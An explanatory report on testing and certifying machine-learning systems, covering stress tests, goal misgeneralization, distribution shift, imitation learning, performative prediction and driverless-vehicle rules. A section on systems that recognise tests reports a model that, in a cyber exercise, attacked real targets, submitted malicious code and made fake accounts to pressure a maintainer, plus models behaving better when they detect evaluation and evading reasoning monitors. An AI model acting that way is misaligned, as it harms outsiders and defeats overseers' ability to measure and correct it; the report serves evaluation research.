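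An assessor can turn the experiment into a routine check. The developer retrains the model several times, changing only the seed, and confirms that the copies score about the same on the ordinary test. The assessor then runs every copy through the same stress tests, which D'Amour and colleagues divide into three types. A stratified test reports results separately for each subgroup, such as children and adults for a pedestrian detector. A shifted test uses data collected under changed conditions, such as with a new camera. A contrastive test alters one feature of an input, such as the colour of a pedestrian's coat, and checks whether the output changes when it shouldn't.

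The last step is to compare the spread between copies with what chance would produce. Suppose five copies of a pedestrian detector all have error rates between 1.6% and 1.8% on the ordinary test. On 1,000 images from unlit country roads, which the ordinary test lacked, they get 5%, 6%, 8%, 9% and 12% wrong. The mean is 8% and the standard deviation is 2.7 percentage points. If every copy had a true error rate of 8%, sampling would produce a standard deviation of about √(0.08 × 0.92 / 1,000), or 0.9 points, and less if the copies tended to fail on the same images. So the copies really do differ, and the ordinary test can't show which is safest.

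If every copy does badly and the spread is small, they probably share a shortcut, and retraining on the same data won't remove it. If the spread is large, some copies may be acceptable, but the training data don't determine how each copy behaves, so getting a good one is a matter of chance. The developers could add examples from country roads or choose the copy that does best there, but they would then need fresh images for the final test.

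Verma's results show both problems. Over five seeds, DistilBERT had a validation F1 of 0.9999 (standard deviation 0.0001) on the training topics and an average precision of 0.861 (standard deviation 0.057) on the new topics. Every copy did worse than the simple classifier, but how much worse depended heavily on the seed.

A stress test also needs enough cases. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) compared methods for correcting shortcuts in models. In all but one of its data sets, the validation data contained only two examples of each rare combination of cue and label. A model could get both right by luck, and validation scores considerably overstated how well the corrected models did on the final test.

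This check covers only the conditions the assessor thought of, so five copies that agree under those conditions may all fail under others. The assessor also has to repeat it after each update, since retraining may produce a different solution.

### An agent that ran past the coin

In reinforcement learning, the reward can leave the system's intended goal unclear. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated this with CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles and monsters to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent received its reward for touching it.

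In those levels, an agent earns the same reward whether its policy is to go to the coin or to the right-hand end. When the researchers put the coin in random places, the agent still avoided the obstacles skilfully but often ran straight past the coin to the end of the level. Testing on new levels with the coin in its usual place would not have revealed this, however many levels were used.

A system that loses its skills in a new setting often fails visibly, for example by driving a robot into a wall. But the CoinRun agent kept its skills and applied them to the wrong target. The researchers saw something similar in a game where the agent has to collect keys to open chests. Keys were scarce during training, and when they were plentiful, the agent collected far more than it could use.

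When the researchers moved the coin in a small share of the training levels, the agent missed it much less often. The assessor of a warehouse robot could look for the same weakness by listing everything that always accompanied success in training, such as a fixed delivery point, and then testing the robot with each of those things separated from the real target. This is easy for a game with one coin but harder in a warehouse or on a road, where many things occur together unnoticed and the assessor can test only the ones someone has thought of.

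The CoinRun experiment shows that an agent can earn full reward throughout training and an ordinary test without having learned to pursue what its designers wanted. CoinRun is a toy environment, so it doesn't show how often such failures occur in real machines.

### Whether a better test score means a better system

There is evidence that ordinary test scores often reliably predict performance in the field, which would make these checks less important. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built new test sets for two standard image collections, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, following the original procedures as closely as possible. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet. But the models that did best on the old tests generally also did best on the new ones, and each extra point on an old test corresponded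 to more than one extra point on the new one.

Miller, Taori and colleagues extended this in 2021, in *Accuracy on the Line*, to many more models and kinds of shift, including satellite images from other regions and wildlife photographs from other cameras. In many cases the models' scores lay close to a straight line, although the relation was weaker for some shifts, such as tumour images from a different hospital. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, give the relation as

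Φ⁻¹(test accuracy) ≈ a · Φ⁻¹(field accuracy)

with the same number a for every model. The function Φ⁻¹ converts an accuracy into a position on the bell curve, so that 84% becomes about 1 and 98% about 2.05. This stretches the scale near 100%, where a rise from 98% to 99% halves the errors. If a is 1.6, a model with 98% accuracy in the test would have about 90% in the field, and one with 99% would have about 93%.

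Salaudeen and colleagues argue that the straight-line relationship between test and field accuracy often results from averaging over very different cases. Many researchers had taken that relationship as a sign that harmful shortcuts are rare in practice. The team trained 1,800 models on chest X-rays from four collections and used 71,433 X-rays from a fifth as the field data. Over the whole fifth collection, the correlation between test and field accuracy was 0.86. But on a subset of 55,000 images, about three quarters of the total, it was −0.60, so models that did better in the test tended to do worse on those images.

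Suppose such a subset makes up three quarters of the test cases. One model gets 80% of the subset and 60% of the other cases right, which makes 75% overall. A second model gets 78% and 90% right, which makes 81% overall. The second model has the higher test score, although it does worse on the subset.

The researchers chose the subset to make the correlation as low as possible, so they might have been able to find a subset with a negative correlation in any data. However, they used one group of models to choose the subset and another to measure the correlation, and it was still negative. Random subsets kept the positive correlation, and subsets of the most often misclassified images had a correlation near zero. The effect varied between data sets. In a collection of drawings and photographs, the largest such subset was only 6% of the images.

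Salaudeen and colleagues acknowledge an opposing view that a cue isn't a harmful shortcut if it helps on average in the field. That view is reasonable for a hospital that cares only about its total number of errors. A safety assessor also has to ask whom the errors affect, and the X-ray subset had a higher share of patients with certain conditions of the lining around the lungs. But finding such a subset requires correct answers for the field images, so an assessor can't use the method before field data exist.

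The choice of benchmark also affects whether a test exposes a model's reliance on a shortcut. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, derive the conditions under which a shift does this, and show that the straight line disappears when those conditions hold. Most of the leading data sets they audited still showed the line, which suggests that shortcuts still work under the shifts in those data sets, just as a camel detector that relies on sand would still work in a second desert.

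Even models that have learned nothing can produce a straight-line relation between test and field accuracy. In *Data Curation Matters*, Mattioli, Ait-Hadichou and colleagues (2025) trained models to predict whether people in various US states earned more than $50,000 a year. Some models gave everyone the same answer, so their accuracy in each state was the share of people for whom that answer was right. Including these models could make test and field accuracy appear more strongly related.

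More recent results on X-rays support a moderate version of the original claim. *STAMP* (Mahbub and Biswas, 2026) compared 44 models trained on NIH images. The models' NIH scores correlated with their scores on three outside collections at 0.79 to 0.83, but at only 0.45 on a fourth, which covered a single disease. The paper also proposes a measure that needs no field data. It checks whether a model's outputs differ less between two X-rays of the same patient than between X-rays of different patients. This measure ranked the models about as well as the NIH score did on the first three collections, but a model could still pass by relying on a shortcut that stays the same from one visit to the next.

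Even a correlation of 0.83 leaves about 31% of the variation between models unexplained. The correlation helps a buyer choose between 44 models, but an assessor approving a single model needs to know its error rate. To predict that rate from the line, the assessor would first have to check several other models against correct answers from the field.

Predicting the rate from unlabelled field data has also proved difficult. *ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested ten methods for doing this on 1,444 models and 29 data sets. The methods worked well when the shift was an artificial corruption, such as added noise, but generally failed on natural shifts. Earlier studies had relied mostly on artificial shifts.

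### Systems that recognise a test

A system built on a large language model may detect from its instructions and surroundings that it is being tested. If it behaves better because of this, the test result will overstate how well it behaves in deployment.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests advanced models before and after release. In July 2026, it ran a hacking exercise that asked Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the institute deliberately runs such tests with access to the open internet and some safety filters off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of the 43 runs, the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations. In the most serious case, the model submitted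 malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it (AISI, 2026). No real-world harm resulted.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the situation in simulation for AISI (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). In its written reasoning, the model frequently described its targets as part of the simulation, and its justifications were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when the researchers asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The team found similar but less prominent results in models from other companies.

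These findings weaken the common excuse that a model behaved badly in a simulation because it had correctly identified that nothing was at stake. A model may call a situation simulated without good reason, and may do the same in real use. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model's reasoning describes the setting as simulated.

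Good behaviour is harder to interpret. In AISI's recreated scenario, newer Claude models attacked less often but more often identified the situation as a test. AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether better training or test recognition explains the drop in attacks, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

OpenAI's results from November 2026 raise the same question. In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the company reported that its two new models took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks than their predecessor. The system card, OpenAI's report on its safety tests, also showed more signs that GPT-6.2 Astra recognised when it was being evaluated. In some tests, the model was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes these findings in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card*.

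A newer model can score better than an older one only because it recognises more of the tests. Suppose a model misbehaves in 2% of the test runs it recognises as tests and in 10% of the others. If it recognises 20% of the runs, its measured rate of misbehaviour is 0.2 × 2% + 0.8 × 10% = 8.4%. A newer model with the same two rates recognises 80% of the runs, so its measured rate is 0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 10% = 3.6%. The newer model's measured rate is less than half the older one's, yet both would misbehave 10% of the time in real use if they never mistook it for a test.

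The assessor can't simply discard the runs in which the model mentions a test, because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it, or mention one without good reason. Even if the assessor knew exactly which runs the model had recognised as tests, discarding them would leave only 200 of 1,000 for the newer model and widen Hoeffding's margin from 4.3 to 9.6 percentage points. In April 2026 AISI reported that two newer models had refused to help with safety research much less often than earlier ones, but said it could not rule out that awareness of being evaluated had changed the models' behaviour.

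## Allowing for what changes once the system acts and learns

Most of the tests described so far give a model inputs that don't depend on its answers. An X-ray, for example, stays the same whatever the model predicts. But a driving system's steering determines what its camera sees a moment later, so even a model that has stopped learning can create its own distribution shift.

### How small errors add up

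Many driving and robot policies come from imitation learning, in which developers record an expert and train a model to choose the same actions. The simplest version, behaviour cloning, is ordinary supervised learning with the expert's actions as labels. A good driver stays near the middle of the lane, so the recordings contain almost no images taken near the kerb. If the cloned policy drifts towards the kerb, it receives images unlike those it was trained on and is more likely to make another mistake.

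Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how much this can cost. Here, let ε be the probability that the policy departs from the expert's action, measured in situations the expert meets, and let T be the number of steps in the task. If one mistake had no effect on the next, the expected number of mistakes would be εT. But after its first mistake the policy may be in unfamiliar situations, where ε no longer applies, and in the worst case it gets every remaining step wrong. The chance of making the first mistake at any particular step is at most ε, and that mistake can spoil at most T steps. Adding this up over all T steps gives

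expected mistakes ≤ T × ε × T = εT²

At ten decisions a second, ten seconds of driving is T = 100 steps. With ε = 0.001, the limit εT² is 10 mistakes, compared with εT = 0.1 if mistakes didn't affect one another. Doubling the length of the drive doubles εT but quadruples εT².

The limit of 10 is slightly higher than it needs to be for a count of mistakes, because a mistake at step 60 can't affect the 59 steps before it. Counting only the remaining steps gives a limit of about 5. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) cites a sequence-prediction problem that nearly reaches this limit. The formula for that problem gives 4.7 expected mistakes for the same ε and T, which is 47 times the simple estimate.

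An assessor who compares the policy's choices with an expert's recordings measures only ε. To find out whether mistakes accumulate, the assessor has to let the policy drive, in simulation or on a track, so that its actions affect the situations it faces next. Engineers call this closed-loop testing.

### Teaching a policy to recover

Ross and colleagues proposed a remedy called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. Developers first train a policy on the expert's recordings. They then let that policy act, record the situations it gets into, and ask the expert for the right action in each one. They add these examples to the data, train a new policy on all of it, and repeat. The final dataset therefore includes the situations that the policy's own mistakes lead to.

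The team tested this in a racing game, on a track where the kart could fall off at any point. A simple controller adjusted the steering five times a second based on a low-resolution image. With behaviour cloning, adding more laps by the expert did not improve performance, because the laps were nearly all alike and none showed how to recover. With DAgger, the kart almost never fell off after five rounds of about 1,000 examples each, and never after fifteen. In a second game, the cloned policy often left Mario stuck against an obstacle, because the expert always jumped well before reaching one and the data contained no example of getting away.

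DAgger's guarantee depends on how easily the expert could recover from a mistake. If one wrong action adds at most u to the total loss when the expert takes over afterwards, the expected extra loss is about uTε, where ε now measures mistakes in the situations the policy itself creates. With u = 5, the earlier example gives 0.5. But a car that has left a mountain road can't recover, so u may be as large as T, which makes the bound εT² again.

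The method also requires an expert who can label thousands of situations, and a half-trained policy has to control the machine, which is harmless in a game but dangerous in traffic. Gahlawat, Aboudonia and colleagues point out in *Distributionally Robust Imitation Learning* (2025) that this kind of access to an expert or a simulator is often too expensive or impossible for safety-critical systems.

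### Whether the accumulation is inevitable

Later papers differ on how often errors accumulate this way. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) proved that in the worst case no algorithm can avoid the quadratic growth, even if it can question the expert. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that the result changes if the policy uses the same parameters at every step, as most neural networks do. They trained the policy with the logarithmic loss, which penalises it according to how little probability it gave the expert's action. If the expert always acts the same way in the same situation, the guaranteed limit on the policy's shortfall from the expert then grows only in proportion to T. In their experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, longer tasks did not increase the shortfall, measured as a share of the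 possible reward.

Robots can do worse than the quadratic limit, because steering angles and motor forces vary continuously and a policy never matches them exactly. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) proved in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* that the error can grow exponentially with the length of the task, even if the machine naturally settles after a disturbance. If each step multiplied a deviation by 1.1, an error of 1 millimetre would reach nearly 14 metres after 100 steps.

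The proof uses two machines with different dynamics, each with its own expert. Each expert's actions stabilise its own machine but would destabilise the other. The recordings don't contain enough information to tell the machines apart, so any smooth policy that imitates the expert well will destabilise one of them. In a simulation of such a case, applying no control eventually did better than every learned policy.

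The result covers smooth policies that react only to the current state. In Simchowitz and colleagues' simulations, action chunking, which means committing to several actions at a time, reduced the accumulation of errors. So did policies that choose at random among several possible actions in a more flexible way. Sufficiently varied expert data also helps. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) studies both chunking and deliberate variation in the data as remedies. The robot in Foster and colleagues' experiment also had continuous actions but showed no such growth, so the result warns that exponential growth can happen but doesn't predict it for a typical robot.

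### A guarantee for imitation under disturbance

A system that imitates an expert perfectly can still go off course if the wind is stronger or the vehicle heavier than when the expert was recorded. In December 2025, Gahlawat and colleagues proposed a controller with separate defences against imitation errors and against such disturbances.

The imitation part trains the policy to match the expert's action and also the rate at which that action would change if the machine were slightly off course. The policy therefore learns something about recovery without needing any recordings of it. A second controller predicts how the machine should move, compares this with how it does move, and attributes the difference to a disturbance. It then adds a correction, filtered to prevent abrupt changes. The average distance between the machine and the expert's path is at most

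ρ(imitation) + ρ(disturbance)

where each ρ is a limit the designers can calculate in advance. The imitation term shrinks roughly in proportion to (log n)/n, where n is the number of expert recordings. Going from 20 recordings to 200 would make it about 5.6 times smaller. The disturbance term doesn't shrink with more recordings.

An assessor would have to check the assumptions behind both terms. Under the expert's control, the machine must return towards its intended path at a known minimum rate. The designers must also know upper limits on the unmodelled forces and on how sharply the policy can react. The combined guarantee compares the machine with the paths in the training set, so it doesn't show how well those paths represent conditions in the field.

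The only test was a simulation of a system described by four numbers, with 20 training recordings and 100 runs. The imitation policy worked as predicted without disturbances but became unstable with them, and adding the second controller stabilised it. This supports giving the two parts separate jobs, but known limits would be much harder to establish for a real vehicle that steers by camera.

### Predictions that change the outcome

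People who act on a system's outputs can also change its data. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, give the example of a bank that charges a higher interest rate to an applicant it considers risky. The higher payments make default more likely. They call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is meant to predict.

Suppose 10% of a group of borrowers would default at the bank's lowest rate, and every percentage point of predicted risk adds half a point to the actual risk. A model trained on old loans predicts 10%, and 15% default. The bank retrains the model, which now predicts 15%, and 17.5% default. Further retraining brings the figure to 20%, where it stays, because 10% + ½ × 20% = 20%. An analyst who looked only at the records would think the borrowers had become less reliable.

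In this example, retraining converges because each change is half the size of the last. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining also converges for a broad class of models, provided the data respond weakly enough to changes in the model. They call the end point performatively stable. At that point the bank's model is perfectly accurate on average, but twice as many people default as at the lowest rate. Perdomo (2025) proves in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* that accurate prediction is always possible despite such feedback, but adds that the predictions are often undesirable.

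Measuring error after deployment can reward a model for making people more predictable. Perdomo and colleagues illustrate this with a coin whose chance of landing heads depends partly on the forecast. Suppose the chance is 70% plus a fifth of the amount by which the forecast exceeds 50%. A forecast of 75% is then exactly right, and its average squared error is 0.1875. A forecast of 83% raises the true chance only to about 77%, so it is too high, but its average squared error is lower, at about 0.183, because a more lopsided coin is easier to predict.

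A prediction can make itself wrong by changing what people do. If a navigation app predicts a jam and every driver avoids the road, the road stays clear. A model retrained on that day's data then predicts a clear road, everyone returns, and the jam forms. Perdomo and colleagues give a mathematical example in which retraining alternates like this forever. The economist Oskar Morgenstern thought that such effects made economic forecasting impossible, according to a later review, *Performative Prediction* (2023). Other scholars replied that at least one forecast will match the outcome it causes, as long as outcomes change continuously with the forecast. The traffic example doesn't meet that condition, because every driver switches at once.

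Medical systems often predict harm so that staff can prevent it. *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* (2024) discusses one example, intensive-care monitors. Suppose an alarm flags 1,000 patients, of whom 400 would deteriorate without treatment, and prompt treatment saves 300 of them. The records then show only 100 deteriorations, so an assessor who counted them would conclude that 90% of the alarms were false. A model retrained on those records would estimate these patients' risk at 10% and might stop flagging them, in which case more would deteriorate.

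An assessor can avoid this bias by running the model silently, as the researchers did in both 2026 studies of the Epic sepsis model. The outcomes then show what happens without the alerts. But a silent trial can't show whether the alerts help. To find that out, the assessor has to compare similar patients whose doctors do and don't receive them.

### When the model keeps learning

In each of these examples, the model's parameters stay fixed between deliberate updates. Online learning removes that limit and adds three problems.

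A model can forget, because training on new examples changes parameters that older skills also depend on. In 1989 the psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen taught a small neural network to add one to a digit and then to add two. It quickly lost most of its ability to add one. The same thing can happen when a car estimates the road's grip with a simple running average that gives each new braking event a weight of 1%. After 500 stops on dry roads, everything the car recorded in winter has a combined weight of 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or 0.7%, so at the first frost its estimate still reflects summer conditions. Developers can reduce forgetting by mixing stored examples into the training, but they have to know which old situations will matter again.

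Bad input can also change the model. In the same car, 100 readings from a faulty sensor would make up 63% of the estimate. People may also supply bad input on purpose. In March 2016, Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot designed to learn from its conversations on Twitter. Users sent it many racist and abusive messages, and within a day it was posting similar ones. Microsoft took it offline and said it had prepared for many kinds of abuse but had overlooked this one. Some of the worst posts came from a function that repeated whatever users typed, so learning was only part of the cause.

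The most basic problem for certification is that there is no fixed model to test. Suppose a hospital's model updates itself every night and doctors check 200 of its answers each day. By Hoeffding's inequality, one day's checks give a margin of error of 9.6 percentage points. Fifty days' checks give 10,000 cases and a margin of 1.4 points, but the result describes the average of fifty different models. If the first forty had an error rate of 1% and the last ten had 6%, the average would be 2%, a third of the current model's error rate. The documents that describe the model also go out of date. In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) recommend that specifications of the conditions a learned component relies on and what it delivers have version numbers and change with the model.

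All three problems are smaller if only a few numbers can change. Researchers at the California Institute of Technology showed this in 2022 with Neural-Fly, a drone controller. They trained a neural network on 12 minutes of flight data and froze it. In flight, the software adjusted only the coefficients that combine the network's outputs into an estimate of the wind's force. In wind-tunnel tests at wind speeds up to 43.6 km/h, the drone followed its path much more closely than with leading conventional controllers. An assessor can set limits on a handful of coefficients and test at those limits, which is impossible for millions of parameters. Gahlawat and colleagues' disturbance controller similarly updates an estimate while the learned policy stays fixed.

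### What regulators allow

The car industry accepted freezing before the UN wrote its rules on driverless vehicles. UNECE's *Views on Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a session report, records that an expert from the carmakers' association OICA agreed that any new version of AI software relevant to a vehicle's approval must itself be approved. OICA and the parts suppliers' association CLEPA then submitted *Industry Position on usage of AI Machine Learning* (2023), which described a sequence of developing, testing, freezing and deploying software. An expert from the International Telecommunication Union praised this sequence as good practice.

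UN Regulation 185 and its companion, Global Technical Regulation 26, both adopted in June 2026, follow the same approach. The law-firm briefing *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (Sandhu, Sutherland and Smith, 2026) explains that the framework assumes driving software will not learn in the vehicle in ways that change its driving in real time, and calls this a prohibition. An assumption is weaker in that it leaves room for a later amendment, but a manufacturer whose cars learned on the road would be outside the conditions for which the rules were written.

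The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) allows more change in medical devices. Under guidance it finalised in December 2024, a manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan with its application. The plan describes the intended modifications, the method for developing and testing each one, and the expected benefits and risks. It may include automatic updates and different adjustments at different hospitals. Once the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. The FDA therefore approves both the model and a procedure for changing it, and that procedure is reliable only if its tests are. For example, if a plan judged an alarm by the outcomes of patients the alarm had helped to save, every update could pass while the alarm got worse.

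EASA's 2024 guidance on machine learning in aviation covers models that finish learning before approval and excludes online learning. The EU's 2023 Machinery Regulation allows for machines with "self-evolving behaviour". It requires an independent body to assess machine-learning safety components with such behaviour, and it requires the control system to keep the machine within a defined task and space. The regulation doesn't define "self-evolving behaviour", so a manufacturer could argue that the phrase excludes a model that stopped learning before sale.

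| Rules | Learning in use | How someone checks a changed model |
|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 185 and GTR 26 | Assumed not to happen | As a new software version |
| FDA change control plans | Possible within an authorised plan | By the tests the plan sets out |
| EASA's 2024 guidance | Not covered | No agreed method for online learning |
| EU Machinery Regulation | Possible within limits | Independent assessment before sale, with fixed limits in use |

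The case for freezing a model is strongest for large fleets. If 100,000 cars run the same frozen model, a test of that model applies to all of them, and engineers can reproduce a crash by replaying its recording. If each car learned separately, there would soon be 100,000 models, each with its own faults and almost no test results.

Freezing a model can also make it less safe over time, because the world keeps changing. Suppose a frozen detector misses 40% of riders on a new type of scooter, but only 1% of other road users. When those riders make up 5% of road users, the overall miss rate is 2.95%, almost three times the approved 1%. The manufacturer can retrain the model centrally and send a tested version to every car, but the cars will keep missing scooters until it arrives. A slow approval process therefore prolongs the danger, which is the best argument for agreeing in advance, as the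 FDA does, on how a manufacturer may make and test routine corrections.

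## Setting the operating limits and building tests that represent them

Freezing a model gives the assessor something fixed to test, but the tests must still represent the conditions in which the system will operate. A random sample of existing recordings rarely does. Dietterich points out that machine-learning teams usually combine data from as many sources as possible, often data collected for another purpose, so nothing guarantees good coverage of the operational design domain (ODD). Safety engineers instead start by defining the ODD and splitting it into scenarios, then assess the hazards, and then design and test the system.

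Take a driverless shuttle that runs along a fixed six-kilometre route between a railway station and a hospital.

### Writing limits that a vehicle can check

An operational design domain (ODD) can restrict the place, the weather, the time of day and the kinds of road and traffic. ISO 34503 (ISO, 2023) is a standard for specifying one. "Good weather" is a poor limit because nobody can say exactly when the weather stops being good. A better ODD for an autonomous shuttle would allow it to drive on a named route between 6 a.m. and 10 p.m., at up to 40 km/h, in rain of up to 4 millimetres an hour, with visibility of at least 150 metres and a road temperature above 3°C. For each limit, the designers also need to name the instrument that will measure the condition and say what the shuttle will do when it reaches the limit, such as pull over and stop.

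Some of those instruments make mistakes. A clock and satellite positioning can check the time and the route, but judging visibility may take a camera and a learned model. The National Academies warn that if an ODD detector relies on a learned component, its errors can threaten safety. To train the detector, developers try to collect examples of every way the system can leave the ODD. They then choose a threshold that catches nearly all departures without too many false alarms.

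Suppose the shuttle's timetable covers 10,000 hours, 200 of them in fog. A detector that recognises 95% of the foggy hours lets the shuttle drive through the other 10. If an hour in fog is 100 times as dangerous as a clear one, those 10 hours add as much risk as 1,000 clear hours, or about 10% of the total clear-weather risk. A more sensitive threshold might catch 99% of the foggy hours and miss only 2. But if it also raised the false-alarm rate from 1% to 5%, the shuttle would stand idle for 490 clear hours instead of 98.

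The National Academies note that the 95% figure also assumes the test data, including the fog, represent the conditions outside the ODD, and recommend that independent teams specify and collect those data. Even then, thick fog may hide pedestrians from the same camera used to detect the fog. A separate visibility sensor at the roadside would make pedestrian detection and fog detection less likely to fail together. At 40 km/h, a shuttle whose detector needs five seconds to respond will travel 56 metres into a fog bank, so the designers should set the limit well inside the conditions the shuttle can handle.

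### From scenarios to failure targets

A scenario is a sequence of situations, such as a shuttle turning right across a cycle lane while a cyclist approaches from behind. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which sets approval rules for fully automated vehicles, divides scenarios into nominal, critical and failure scenarios. In a nominal scenario, the cyclist slows and lets the shuttle turn. In a critical scenario, the cyclist swerves in front of the shuttle or low sun blinds the camera. In a failure scenario, part of the vehicle breaks, for example when a camera stops working halfway through the turn.

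The team then rates each scenario by how often it will occur and how badly a failure could hurt someone. Suppose the operator accepts 0.001 serious injuries a year from each scenario, the shuttle meets a cyclist on a right turn 7,000 times a year, and one failure in ten would cause a serious injury. The highest acceptable failure rate is 0.001 / (7,000 × 0.1), or about 1.4 per million encounters. A child might step out from behind a parked bus only 50 times a year, but half of the failures in that case would cause a serious injury, so the limit is 0.001 / (50 × 0.5), or 40 per million encounters.

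The right turn therefore needs a failure rate 28 times lower, although each failure is less likely to injure someone. An average error rate over all recordings would hide this difference. The National Academies recommend setting separate accuracy targets for each scenario and training the model to give more weight to the more harmful mistakes. Whether testing can show that a system meets a target as low as 1.4 per million depends on how much testing is feasible.

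### Covering a million combinations

Each scenario has many versions. Suppose the right turn depends on ten conditions, including the light, the rain, the cyclist's speed and the colour of the cyclist's clothes, and the team picks four values for each. That gives 4¹⁰, or 1,048,576, combinations. At one minute each, running them all on a track would take about two years without a break.

Pairwise testing requires only that every pair of values from two different conditions appear together in at least one test. There are 45 ways to choose two of the ten conditions, and each choice has 4 × 4 = 16 combinations of values, which makes 720 pairs. Each test covers 45 pairs, so a suite needs at least 720 / 45 = 16 tests. With ten conditions, some pairs must repeat, so 16 tests are not enough, but a standard construction covers all 720 pairs in 28.

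Those 28 tests can miss a fault that appears only when three conditions occur together. If the shuttle fails to detect cyclists only when it is dusk, it is raining and they are wearing dark clothing, the suite will include each pair of these conditions but perhaps never all three. The ten conditions have 120 × 64 = 7,680 possible triples of values. Each test covers 120 of them, so 28 tests cover at most 3,360 and miss at least 56%. Covering every triple takes at least 64 tests, and covering every combination of four values takes at least 256.

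Pairwise testing suits ordinary software because many bugs depend on only one or two settings. There is less reason to expect this of a neural network, whose output can depend on the whole image. A sensible compromise is to run the 28 tests and then add all 64 combinations of the three most worrying conditions from the hazard analysis. But a single pass in each test is weak evidence about the failure rate, and testing cyclists at 10 and 15 km/h leaves the speeds in between untested.

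Coverage may soon become a legal requirement. UN Regulation 185 would bind the countries that apply it, while Global Technical Regulation 26 is a template for national rules, according to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026). Regulation 185 will take effect unless more than a fifth of the contracting parties object within six months of 30 July 2026, according to a United Nations treaty notice (2026).

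Foretellix's *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage* quotes the regulation as calling for the "methodology, metrics, and targets used to determine reasonable ODD coverage". Foretellix sells software for measuring coverage, so it has an interest in a strict reading, but the passages it quotes do require manufacturers to explain how they chose their scenarios, including those at the edges of the ODD. The passages leave the choice of metric and target to the manufacturer, who could therefore report 100% pairwise coverage for the shuttle. The assessor would then have to ask about the missing triples.

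### Dividing the tests between simulation, track and road

Manufacturers will have to support their case with all three kinds of testing, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). Assessors will judge the tests' combined coverage, so evidence from one setting can fill a gap in another.

| Setting | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
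| Simulation | Failures across thousands of variations, including crashes | Anything the simulator leaves out or gets wrong |
| Test track | How the real sensors, brakes and tyres perform in a planned scenario | Natural behaviour, since dummies and hired drivers follow a script |
| Public road | Situations nobody planned, and how people react to the vehicle | Rare or dangerous events, which testers can't safely cause |

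For the shuttle, the team could simulate all 92 versions of the right turn, running each many times with small changes. It could then repeat on the track the versions in which the shuttle came closest to a collision, along with a few easy ones to check the simulator. Last, the team would run trials on public roads with a safety driver, mainly to find situations missing from the scenario list.

Simulation comes in several forms. Engineers can run only the driving software on an ordinary computer, connect the vehicle's actual control unit to a simulated world, or drive a real vehicle on an empty track while feeding its sensors artificial traffic. Each successive form replaces more of the simulation with real equipment and costs more per test. The European Commission also distinguishes closed-loop tests from open-loop ones, which play back recorded traffic whatever the vehicle does.

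The results of road tests depend on where companies hold them. Kettering University's *Kettering Students' Published Research Identifies Gaps in Autonomous Vehicle Testing* reports that none of the 33 US cities where companies had begun or committed to such tests by 2019 was rural by the researchers' definition. The list was still mostly urban after the researchers added six more places in 2025. A long record of safe driving in those places would be weak evidence that a vehicle can drive safely on an unlit farm road in winter.

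### Why simulated and real results differ

The sim-to-real gap is the difference between a system's behaviour in simulation and in the physical world. It has several sources, and engineers measure each one differently.

Simulated sensors produce cleaner data than real ones. A rendered image may lack the dirt on the lens, the glare from a wet road or the electronic noise of a cheap camera. Even an image that looks realistic to a person can mislead a neural network, which may respond to details that people don't notice. The network may miss a rendered cyclist that it would have detected on the road, or detect one only because its outline is unnaturally sharp. To measure the difference, engineers can recreate a recorded scene in the simulator and compare how often the network detects the same objects in both versions. A simpler check, described in 51WORLD's *智驾L2/L3强标实施倒计时！SimOne构建高可信准入验证体系*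 (2026), compares real and simulated pictures of a chequerboard, which tests the camera's geometry but not whether the network would detect a cyclist.

Errors in a simulator's physics change how the simulated vehicle moves. The distance a vehicle needs to brake is v² / 2μg, where v is its speed, μ the friction between tyre and road, and g the acceleration due to gravity. At 40 km/h, the shuttle needs 7.9 metres on a dry road with a μ of 0.8, but 12.6 metres on a wet road with a μ of 0.5. If the simulator assumed a dry road, it would show the shuttle braking in time for a cyclist 10 metres ahead, but on a wet road the shuttle would hit the cyclist.

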